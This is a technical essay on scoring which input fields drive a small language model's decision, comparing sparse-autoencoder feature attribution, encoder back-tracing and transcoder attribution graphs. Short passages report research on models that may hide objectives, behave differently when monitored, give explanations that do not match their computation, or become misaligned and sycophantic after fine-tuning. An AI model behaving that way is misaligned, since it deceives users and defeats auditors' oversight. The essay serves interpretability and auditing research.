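# Using sparse autoencoder features to find which input fields drive a small language model's decision

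## What it means for an input field to drive a decision

Attribution in machine learning is the task of working out which parts of a model's input were responsible for its output. In a narrow version of the task, a small language model reads a description of a car and says yes or no to buying it. The description has ten *fields*, whose values vary from car to car: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. The task is to find which of these fields decided the answer.

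The car example comes from *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of small models trained to follow hidden decision rules. Five of the fields take two values each (for example, the condition is New or Used), and five are numbers (for example, the price ranges from $5,000 to $100,000).

### Relevance by resampling

Take one car, draw a new value for one field, leave the other nine as they were, and run the model again. If the answer sometimes changes, the field is *decision-relevant*. Zhong and colleagues resample each field 10,000 times with the others fixed, and count it as relevant if the answer changes with a probability above 1 percent. Taken over the whole range of cars, field j is relevant when

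P( f(x) ≠ f(x with field j redrawn) ) > 0.01

where f(x) is the model's answer to prompt x. A threshold above zero makes sense because trained models make occasional mistakes, and a field that sets off a stray error once in thousands of draws has not decided much.

The definition averages over cars, so a field can be relevant even if it has no effect on the answer for some cars. Suppose a model answers yes only to used cars under $20,000. If half the cars are new and prices are spread evenly over the range, redrawing the price changes the answer about 13 percent of the time overall, but never for a new car. Price still counts as relevant. An attribution tool, however, produces a *field score*, one number per field and prompt. A tool that gives price a score near zero on a new car is right about that car, but will look wrong when checked against the list of relevant fields.

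The definition does not refer to the model's internals. Someone who could ask the car model 100,000 questions of their choice (10,000 per field) could find which fields drive its decision from its answers alone. Internal tools are worth considering when only a few questions can be asked, or when nobody knows which values to try.

### Present, represented, used

A simple rule is to say yes if the condition is Used. Zhong and colleagues give an example of a model applying this rule to a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259. The model answers yes. All ten fields are *present* in the prompt, but the model *uses* only the condition field.

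Representation is a looser notion that falls in between. A field is *represented* at some point in the model if an observer could recover its value from the activations there, which are the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Zhong and colleagues ran the BMW prompt through a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many parts with short labels. One part, labelled "references to the BMW brand and its products", was strongly active in a late layer, although the brand has no bearing on the answer. Another active part concerned automobile safety, which is not a field at all. If the labels are right, the model represents information that the rule doesn't need, including some that the prompt doesn't contain. The model may also fail to represent a field at some points. The word "white" leaves a trace at its own position in the text, but the colour may not be recoverable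 at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. The condition must still reach that point in some form for the model to follow its rule.

Colour can be present in the input without being represented where it could affect the decision, and brand can be represented without being used. Only the condition is present, represented and used. Someone with a list of active features can see which fields are represented, but wants to know which are used.

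Work on probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, separates whether a property can be read from whether the model uses it. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) concluded that probes can show how extractable a property is, and left it to causal methods to find out which properties the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction one of its principles for the field and cites earlier experiments in which a probe's accuracy did not track how much the model relied on the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from object positions, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing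 them flipped predictions even though probes found little there.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish between showing that a component affects the output and knowing what it computes. The question of which fields drive a decision is only about effects on the output, so an answer names the fields and can leave open how the model combines them.

### From the prompt to the answer

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called its embedding. A field often covers several tokens. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, write one layer (leaving out a normalisation step) as

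h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here the attention block, Attn, moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. The running sum h is the *residual stream*. Every block only adds to it, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus all the contributions so far, which makes it natural to decompose.

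At the last token the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, or logit. For a yes/no question two of them matter, and attribution methods work with their difference:

Δ(x) = logit(yes) − logit(no)

A positive *logit difference*, Δ, means yes. Explaining Δ instead of the answer is practical because Δ moves smoothly and so has a derivative, while the answer jumps from one value to the other. The drawback is that a field can change Δ without changing the answer. For example, changing the colour might move Δ from 6 to 4 on every car and never change an answer. Colour would then be irrelevant as measured by resampling, but a correct account of Δ would still give it some weight.

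The *gradient* of Δ with respect to a vector is its derivative with respect to that vector. If the vector changes by a small amount δ, Δ changes by roughly the dot product of the gradient and δ. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient for every token, which is why many methods use it. But swapping New for Used is not a small change, so the estimate can be wrong.

To know in advance which fields are relevant, researchers train the model to follow a *planted rule*, which they choose and which determines the relevant fields. They do this by *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on new examples, such as cars labelled by the rule. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce how many numbers must be trained. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA, up to a scaling factor. For a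 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Zhong and colleagues used rank 8 and put adapters on only two of the attention matrices, so their training did not change the MLP weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

The residual stream is hard to interpret one number at a time because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. According to a popular hypothesis called superposition, models store more concepts than they have dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is based on the assumption that something like it is true.

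The SAE takes one activation vector h and rewrites it in two steps:

encoder: z = σ(Eh + b)
decoder: ĥ = Dz + c

The vector z is much longer than h (16,384 entries is a common size) and nearly all of its entries are zero. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and in this literature a *feature* is one such direction. The matching entry of z is the feature's activation, its strength at that token. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a large body of text to minimise

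‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which penalizes the SAE for losing information. The second adds up the sizes of the activations, and λ sets how strongly training pushes them towards zero. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to compensate, without becoming any sparser.

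SAEs differ mainly in σ, the rule that selects which features stay active. For example, the encoder might produce 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 for four features.

- **ReLU** sets negative values to zero and keeps 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4. It depends on the penalty for further sparsity, and since the penalty charges for size as well as number, clearly present features come out weaker than they should.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest values, here 3.0 and 1.2 if k is 2, and needs no penalty. In practice k commonly lies between 32 and 150.
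- **JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each feature. With thresholds of 0.5, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.5, it keeps 3.0 and 0.4 and drops 1.2, because the second feature has a higher bar to clear.

Early work used ReLU SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained them on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which are far smaller than the models now in use. Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, and Llama Scope, its counterpart for Llama-3.1-8B, uses TopK.

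A trained SAE produces thousands of directions without names. To get a *feature description*, Cunningham and colleagues collected passages where the feature was active and had GPT-4 write a short text saying what they had in common. A language model then used that text to predict the feature's activation on other passages, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This procedure has since become standard. The first five features in one layer of their smaller model scored between −0.11 and 0.57, with "Legal terms and court case references" at 0.19. On average, the features scored well above single units and other decompositions, but the advantage shrank with depth and had almost gone by the final layer, close to where the model forms its answer.

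Descriptions of this kind start from the text that activates a feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from output-based descriptions, which list the words whose scores the feature raises most. Neither kind refers to the decision being studied. A feature described as responding to the condition of goods would have the same description in a model that buys used cars and in one that decides by price.

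A feature that is clearly active, or that a probe picks up, does not necessarily drive the model's decision. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE features in Gemma-2-9B by how closely they aligned with a truthfulness probe, and again by how strongly the model's True/False logit difference responded to them. The top hundred features in each ranking had only twelve in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When the team ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12 versus 8.5 percent, so the direction of the result is more certain than its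 size.

### Auditors and small models

Most of the interest comes from auditing. Zhong and colleagues describe an auditor who must establish whether a seemingly helpful model pursues a hidden objective. The simplest method is to ask the model for its reasons, but models can produce fluent reasons that do not match the computation behind the answer. In another of their scenarios, the model judges whether a request violates policy, and the fields include the level of oversight and whether logging is on. An auditor would want to know whether the model's answer depends on whether it is being monitored, and could hardly rely on the model's own explanation to find out.

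Barez and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether models have special insight into themselves. Models sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. In another test, however, they predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models.

Most of the experiments use small models, especially Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Gemma Scope already provides trained SAEs for it, and software exists for tracing graphs through them. Fine-tuning small models takes little enough compute to repeat many times. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models, each with its own sampled rule, so they could average results over many rules. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers mainly use models of this size to validate methods before scaling them up.

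### Three ways to score a field

The feature approach estimates how much each active feature contributed to the logit difference, then converts these attributions into field scores. It can match feature descriptions to field names, or pass the attributions back through the encoder to the input tokens. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), a study of language models in clinical neuroscience, uses the second method. The graph approach links tokens, features and the answer in an *attribution graph* for one prompt. It usually uses transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate what an MLP computes. Scoring at the input uses no dictionary. It takes the gradient of Δ with respect to the embeddings and sums the result over each field's tokens.

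The two views differ on whether an SAE's dictionary is worth using. Barez and colleagues class input attribution as a way of measuring influence, and use SAEs and circuits to study the mechanism. On that view, a score at the input leaves out the steps in between, and features or graphs could show which of those steps a field's influence passes through. The reply is that "which field mattered?" is a question about influence. The gradient at the input is already computed through every layer, whereas a dictionary reconstructs the activations imperfectly and then needs labels to connect its features with fields, and either step could lose information about which field mattered.

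## The case for scoring fields with sparse autoencoder features

A score at the input can show that a model's answer depends on the token "2016", but not how the model used it. The model may have used the token as evidence that the car is old, or that it has a modern engine. People who favour sparse autoencoders want to distinguish these cases. If each feature stands for one concept, a list of the features that changed the logit difference shows which concepts the model used, as well as which parts of the prompt affected its answer.

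This hope rests largely on features being easier to interpret than *neurons*, the single units of a network. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable features and neurons were. They rated features significantly higher, and rated features that mattered for the model's behaviour higher than random ones. Explanations in terms of features were also shorter. When the model had to choose between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 components explained most of its performance, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues note that this comparison favours features, because some of those components are error terms, each a whole vector of what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

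*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a post from OpenAI, gives another reason to score features instead of the raw input. The same features recur across tokens and prompts, so researchers can average their scores over many prompts to reduce noise. Scores for individual words in free text can't be averaged this way, but scores for fields can, since every car has a price. This advantage therefore matters less here.

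### From activation to attribution

Take the activation vector h at one token in one layer. The SAE's reconstruction ĥ misses part of it. Call the missing part ε = h − ĥ. Then

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c + ε

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction (a column of D) and c is the decoder's constant term. Marks and colleagues splice the right-hand side into the forward pass in place of h. The two sides are equal, so the model's answer stays the same. But the logit difference Δ is now a function of the feature activations, and one can differentiate it with respect to each of them while holding ε fixed.

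Let g be the gradient of Δ with respect to h. Raising zᵢ a little moves h along dᵢ, so Δ changes at the rate g · dᵢ. Removing the feature takes its activation from zᵢ to zero, which lowers Δ by roughly

aᵢ = zᵢ (g · dᵢ)

The *feature attribution* is a feature's activation times the gradient along its decoder direction. A positive score means the feature pushed the model towards yes. One forward and one backward pass give the score of every feature at every token.

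The splice takes one line of code. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) replaces h with h + ĥ − sg(ĥ), where the software treats sg(ĥ) as a constant when it computes derivatives. The two copies of ĥ cancel in the forward pass, and the first copy lets gradients reach the features.

The feature scores at one token add up to g · (ĥ − c). The rest of g · h comes from the constant term, g · c, and the error, which has its own score, g · ε. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance in activations, and removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. Feature scores can therefore miss some of a field's influence even if every score is correct.

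Suppose the model answers yes to a car with Δ = 1.5. Feature A responds to the BMW brand, with an activation of 6.0 and a gradient of 0.05, so its score is 0.30. Feature B responds to second-hand goods, with an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.9, so its score is 1.80. A's activation is three times B's, but B's attribution score is six times A's. If the scores are accurate, removing A would lower Δ to 1.2 and leave the answer at yes, while removing B would lower Δ to −0.3 and change the answer.

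The two rankings can disagree because a feature's effect on the answer depends on more than its activation. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes it, the encoder's weights determine when a feature activates, and the decoder direction is what the feature then adds to the residual stream. How much this addition changes the answer depends on how later layers respond to it, and they may hardly respond at all.

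Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, report an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by a statistical measure of how closely their activations are associated with the model's output across many prompts. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. They picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

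### What to compare the feature with

The formula above compares the feature's current activation with zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the average over a large set of prompts instead. They also skip the encoder and measure a feature's strength by projecting the activation vector onto the decoder direction. Written for the logit difference, their score is

(g · dᵢ) ((h − h̄) · dᵢ)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. The choice matters for fields. Suppose feature B has an activation of 2.0 for every car. Compared with zero it scores 1.80, but compared with its average over cars it scores nothing. A feature that never varies may well push the model towards yes, but it can't explain why one car gets a yes and another a no.

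A third option is to compare two prompts. Marks and colleagues do this when they have pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For the car model, one could change the condition from Used to New and record the activations again. If B falls from 2.0 to 0.5, its predicted effect on Δ is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.9 = −1.35. Features whose activations don't change have a predicted effect of zero. But this method takes an extra forward pass for each changed field, and that pass already shows whether the answer changes.

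Whatever the reference, a gradient taken at one point can mislead. Suppose a feature adds 2 to Δ for each unit of activation up to 1, and nothing beyond that. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, and so is the score, although removing the feature would lower Δ by 2. *Integrated gradients* reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the reference and the current value. With zero as the reference, the version that Marks and colleagues use is

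aᵢ = zᵢ × (average of ∂Δ/∂zᵢ at 0, z/N, 2z/N, …, (N−1)z/N)

with N = 10. Here z is the whole vector of activations, so all the features of a layer shrink together. In the example, the ten points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 2 at the first four and zero at the others, which averages to 0.8 and gives a score of 2.4. This is much closer to the true effect of 2 than zero was. The price is about ten times as many passes, and a separate run for each layer. Marks and colleagues found the plain score accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients in their experiments.

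### Do high-scoring features matter to the model?

The most direct test is to remove the highest-scoring features and see whether the model's answers change. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Input Activations*, under the name GradSAE, using Gemma 2 9B Instruct with a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 9. They gave the model SQuAD questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then set the top features to zero at every token, choosing them either by average activation or by average activation times gradient. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched exactly.

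| Features removed | Chosen by activation | Chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 |
| 30 | 75.4 | 37.8 |
| Half of the number active at the last token | 53.4 | 30.6 |

Removing the lowest-scoring features left at least 98 percent of answers unchanged under both rankings. So a few features largely determine the answer, and the gradient helps to find them. In a second experiment, the team swapped in the top features from another question about the same passage to see whether the model would answer the other question instead. This rarely worked. In the best case, with ten features, 8.0 percent of answers exactly matched the other question's answer when the team chose features by attribution, and 4.6 percent when they chose by activation.

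Unlike the derivation above, GradSAE passes the reconstruction to the later layers without adding the error back, so its scores apply to a slightly altered model. It also averages each feature's score over all tokens, which discards the position information needed to score fields. Shu and colleagues did not check the scores against the parts of the input that mattered. They could have done a rough check on SQuAD, where the answer is a known span of the passage.

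Guo and colleagues compared gradients with a linear probe on eleven tasks and four models, including Gemma-2-2B. They used each method to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. Where the removal had any effect, the gradient got the direction right in 91 to 97 percent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 percent. The probe scored below 50 percent partly because it was applied only to the last token. It predicted no change for features that never activate there, and this counted as wrong for the many that did matter. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction near zero. Field scores should therefore cover earlier tokens too, because a feature can carry a field's influence while being active only on those tokens.

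Gradients also helped to choose features. On all four models, feature sets chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation with the output. They also outperformed sets chosen by the statistical method from the Turkish example on three models, but not on Gemma-2-2B, the model that most work on this question uses.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's December 2025 post tested attribution on two misbehaving models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They sampled 35 pairs of completions, each pair containing one aligned and one misaligned completion of the same prompt, and picked the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the aligned and misaligned completions. For comparison, they picked the 100 features whose activation differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. They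 then added or subtracted each feature's direction while the model was writing, and had GPT-5 grade the results. The attribution list contained more features that could shift the model's behaviour, and the average shift was larger. They found the same with 148 pairs from the second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

Some of the attribution list's advantage may come from pairing rather than from gradients, because that list was built from paired completions by one model, while the activation list was built by comparing two models. The post also had no input fields to test, and its method averages attribution over the whole prompt.

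These experiments all use dictionaries trained without a particular decision in mind. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, fit the dictionary to the task. Their method, ClassifSAE, adds a classifier head to the SAE and a training term that controls how often features activate. They compared it with a standard TopK SAE and three other ways of extracting concepts (ConceptShap, independent component analysis and HI-Concept) on several classification benchmarks and language models. They report that ClassifSAE's features have more causal influence on the classification and are easier to interpret. This suggests that a general-purpose dictionary may be a handicap for studying a single decision. However, they didn't test whether the extracted concepts can be traced back to named fields of known relevance.

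Marks and colleagues had a better idea of what drove their model's decisions. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use either profession or gender. It mostly learned gender. On a balanced set with men and women in both jobs, its predictions matched gender 87.4 percent of the time and profession 61.9 percent of the time.

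Attribution identified 67 features. The researchers examined what each responded to, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and removed them. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 percent, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0 percent, close to chance. Further training on the original data raised profession accuracy to 93.1 percent, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing 55 neurons instead gave only 75.5 percent accuracy on profession, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them.

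Here attribution and human reading together found a signal that the model used. That is good evidence for the approach, but gender in a biography is spread over names, pronouns and other words rather than contained in one field, and one would expect features to help most with spread-out signals like this. The experiment also didn't check whether the scores would rank gender above something that the classifier ignored.

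### By position

None of these experiments turned feature scores into field scores. The simplest way is to credit each field with the features that are active on its tokens:

S(field) = sum of aᵢ over all features i and all tokens of the field

The assumption is that the features active on a token came from that token. This is true at the start of the model, but every attention block can bring in information from earlier in the prompt. If the condition comes before the price, the activations at the price token may contain information about the condition, and its effect would be attributed to the price. Features at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms, don't belong to any field.

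Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025, *DePass*) gave Llama-3.1-8B a passage that mentions "climate change" and later "environmental considerations". A late-layer feature for climate change had an activation of 7.5 at "environmental". When they traced that activation to its sources, "climate" had contributed 9.4 and "environmental" itself −0.7, so scoring words by where the feature was active would have picked the wrong word.

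Another problem is that adding up the scores of all the features at a token gives g · (ĥ − c), as shown above, which has no separate terms for individual features. Apart from the error and the constant term, this is the gradient times the activation, which one can compute without an SAE. The SAE changes the field score only if one selects only some of the features or adds up absolute values.

### By description

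The second way is to match each feature's description with the field names. Every feature whose description mentions price counts towards the price field's score, wherever in the prompt it is active. This avoids the problem of information moving between tokens, and it can use the features at the last token.

Scoring fields this way assumes that the feature descriptions are accurate, and specific enough to match each feature to a field. In the car prompt, a feature for "references to the BMW brand" clearly belongs to the brand field, but a feature for four-digit numbers could belong to the year or to a low price. If the model combines two fields early on, the feature that matters most may respond to "cheap used cars", and someone has to decide how to divide its score between the fields.

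A description can also be right about what activates a feature but give little idea of what the feature does. For example, GPT-5 described the top feature in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's case studies as being about long political argument, based on the passages that activated it most. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing added the feature to the model's activations, the model wrote provocative and aggressive text, and the rate of misaligned answers rose by 53 percent. Someone searching the descriptions for misalignment would probably have missed this feature.

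### Back through the encoder

The third way is to ask which input tokens made the feature active, and it needs no descriptions. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, do this in two steps. First they give each feature an importance ψᵢ, using any attribution method. Then they pass it back by the chain rule:

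Φₖ = Σᵢ ψᵢ · (∂zᵢ/∂h) · (∂h/∂xₖ)

Here xₖ is one entry of the input embeddings, ∂h/∂xₖ is the effect of that entry on the layer's activations, and ∂zᵢ/∂h is the effect of those activations on the feature. Summing Φₖ over a field's tokens gives that field's score.

The result's meaning depends on ψ. If ψᵢ is the gradient of Δ with respect to zᵢ, the formula is the chain rule, and Φ is the gradient at the input except for the part that passes through the SAE's error. In that case, using features gives no information beyond what a backward pass to the input would give. If ψᵢ is the attribution, strongly active features get extra weight.

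For example, suppose each field is a single number, feature B rises by 0.5 per unit of condition, and feature A rises by 1.5 per unit of brand. With attributions as weights, condition scores 1.80 × 0.5 = 0.90 and brand scores 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45. With gradients as weights, they score 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075. Condition comes first either way, but it scores six times as high as brand with gradients and only twice as high with attributions, because the irrelevant brand feature is so active.

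The derivatives also miss any features that switch on or off when Used becomes New. This switching has a large effect in TopK SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that the features entering or leaving the selection contributed a vector that was, at the median, 1.56 times as long as the whole change in activation.

DePass, the method behind the climate example, avoids derivatives. It writes the activation vector at each token t as a sum of parts, one for each input token m:

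h(t) = Σₘ h(t, m)

At the embedding layer, each token has only its own part. The parts then pass through the model separately. Attention moves them around with the weights that the model used on the original prompt, and normalisation scales them all by the same amount. Each MLP neuron fires as it originally did, and DePass divides its output among the parts in the proportions

α(m) = exp(f · h(t, m)) / Σₘ′ exp(f · h(t, m′))

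where f is the vector of the neuron's input weights. The parts still add up to the original vector at every layer. For any direction v, such as that of an SAE feature, v · h(t) therefore splits exactly into one term v · h(t, m) per input token. To get a field score, one could add up the terms for the field's tokens and multiply by the gradient of Δ along the feature's decoder direction. Hong and colleagues stop at the feature's activation.

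The parts can add up exactly even if the division is wrong. Hong and colleagues call their rule for MLPs heuristic, and chose it because it worked better than two alternatives. On factual questions to Llama-2-7B, masking the tenth of tokens that their rule ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer by 81 percent, compared with 65 and 59 percent for the other rules. DePass also keeps attention fixed, which is a stronger assumption. If a car's condition determines whether the model attends to its price, DePass gives the condition no credit for that effect.

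The best evidence for tracing information to its source comes from an experiment that used a linear probe instead of an SAE. Hong and colleagues put a false statement in front of a factual question, which lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 57.5 to 10.2 percent. They then masked the tokens that seemed responsible. TACS, an earlier method that scores by position, masks the tokens whose own activations the probe classifies as untruthful. This raised accuracy to 25.7 percent. Masking the same number of tokens, but choosing those that DePass identified as the source of the untruthful signal, raised it to 43.1 percent. DePass did better in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and TACS did better on one dataset with both Qwen2 models. Hong and colleagues didn't measure whether DePass had found the false statement, although they knew where it was. For SAE features, they give three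 worked examples but no test.

### A clinical model with named inputs

Of these studies, only the one by Mamalakis and colleagues traces feature scores back to named parts of an input. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a language model that classifies text, on descriptions of patients from an Alzheimer's study. The model distinguished patients with the disease from healthy controls with 72 percent accuracy. The text falls into nine groups by type of information, including demographic data and cognitive tests, and these groups are much like fields.

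The team applied six attribution methods to the model's last layer, with and without an SAE. They also trained a network, the Transformer Explanation Optimizer, to merge the six results into one. They mainly measured stability, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input or the model's output changes slightly (lower is better). For Alzheimer's patients, adding the SAE improved the optimizer's input stability from 5.05 to 1.62 and its output stability from 16.35 to 12.93. But for gradient times activation, the score derived earlier, input stability went from 5.61 to 5.63 and output stability stayed at 16.93. The gain therefore depends on the optimizer, whose training objective includes both stability measures. Stability is also a weak test, since a method that selected the same field for every patient would be perfectly stable.

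The lists of important groups depend on the variant. For healthy controls, the optimizer with an SAE mostly highlighted a questionnaire on daily activities. Adding a further constraint shifted the emphasis to demographic data and a memory test, though the questionnaire stayed on the list. Mamalakis and colleagues note that earlier research has linked several of the highlighted tests to Alzheimer's disease. But those links are evidence about the disease, and a model that is wrong about more than a quarter of patients may be relying on something else.

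They also tested whether ChatGPT-5.1 could make clinical sense of the highest-scoring tokens. Without the SAE, the tokens pointed to artefacts of the task, such as the number of instructions and patterns resembling labels, whereas with it they pointed to memory problems and demographic risk factors. The team took this as a success for the SAE, but if the classifier relied on artefacts, the explanation without the SAE was the accurate one. To tell which explanation was accurate, they would have needed a model whose rule they knew in advance, as in Pando.

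## The case for tracing fields through attribution graphs

Suppose the two highest-scoring features for a car have the descriptions "second-hand goods" and "low prices". The low-price feature may be active because of the price field, or only because the car is used. A list of features can't distinguish these cases, because it gives each feature's effect on the answer but not what activated it. An attribution graph has edges from tokens to features, from features to later features, and from features to the answer, so one can trace a field's influence from its tokens to the answer.

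Tracing the path from input to answer can show how a model uses a number. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In their graph, each number reaches the answer by several routes, one for its last digit and others for its approximate size. When they inverted the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect from the graph. For a car, a graph might similarly show whether the model used the price's approximate size or reacted to one of its digits.

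### Transcoders

SAEs are awkward for this purpose. An SAE splits up the activations at one point in the model, but between two such points there are usually MLPs, which are nonlinear. The effect of one feature on a later one then depends on everything else that enters those MLPs. A *transcoder* avoids this by imitating the MLP. It has an encoder, a sparse vector z and a decoder, like an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input h and learns to predict the MLP's output. In the notation used so far, the training loss in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) is

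‖Dz + c − MLP(h)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder feature reads from the residual stream along its encoder direction and writes to it along its decoder direction. The only nonlinear step comes between the two and sets the feature's activation.

Ameisen and colleagues use *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph, because models often keep information available by activating similar features in layer after layer. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path length from a token to the answer was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. However, the model itself may pass the information through layers that the graph skips.

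### Building the graph

Putting transcoders in place of all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*, which is only a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the largest cross-layer transcoder led to the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and its normalisation factors. Both stay fixed from then on.
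2. They replace each MLP with the transcoder features that are active on this prompt.
3. They add back whatever the transcoder missed at each token and layer, as a constant vector. Each of these vectors becomes an *error node*.

The corrected copy gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so the direct effect of a source s on a target t is a product:

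A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = dₛᵀ J eₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is its decoder direction and eₜ is the encoder direction of t. The matrix J combines all the routes from s to t through fixed attention and residual connections. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for per-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder requires summing the product over all the layers that s writes to before t.

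The embedding replaces aₛdₛ when the source is a token, and the error vector replaces it when the source is an error node. If the target is the logit difference Δ, eₜ is the direction that raises Δ. Apart from constant terms, the edges entering a feature add up to its *pre-activation*, the value its activation is computed from. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same target. The results form a matrix N. Its entries give the influence along single edges, the entries of N² give the influence along paths of two edges, and so on. The total influence is

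N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by total influence on the output and keep the top ones that account for 80 percent of it. They then keep the edges that account for 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

### From paths to a field's share

In the earlier used-car example, Δ = 1.5 and feature B, which responds to second-hand goods, has an activation of 2.0. Suppose three nodes feed the answer: B, the token "Used" and the price token.

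| Edge | Value | Share of what enters the target |
|---|---|---|
| B → Δ | 1.80 | 0.72 |
| "Used" → Δ | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Price → Δ | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| "Used" → B | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Price → B | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Error → B | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The condition has a direct share of 0.08 in the answer and a share of 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54 through B, for a total of 0.62. The price has a share of 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.72 = 0.31, and the error node has the remaining 0.07.

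If we also keep the signs, the condition contributes 0.20 + 0.75 × 1.80 = 1.55 to Δ, the price contributes −0.50 + 0.15 × 1.80 = −0.23, and the error contributes 0.18, which add up to 1.5. The price pushes the answer towards no directly and towards yes through B, so it has almost a third of the influence but a small net effect. A field's signed total is closer to what resampling measures, since a new price would change both paths at once.

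Both figures avoid the problems of scoring fields by position or by description. However, one backward pass through the corrected copy, from Δ to the embeddings, would give the same signed totals, so the graph isn't needed to get one number per field. The graph also shows the paths from each field to Δ, such as the price's two opposing paths.

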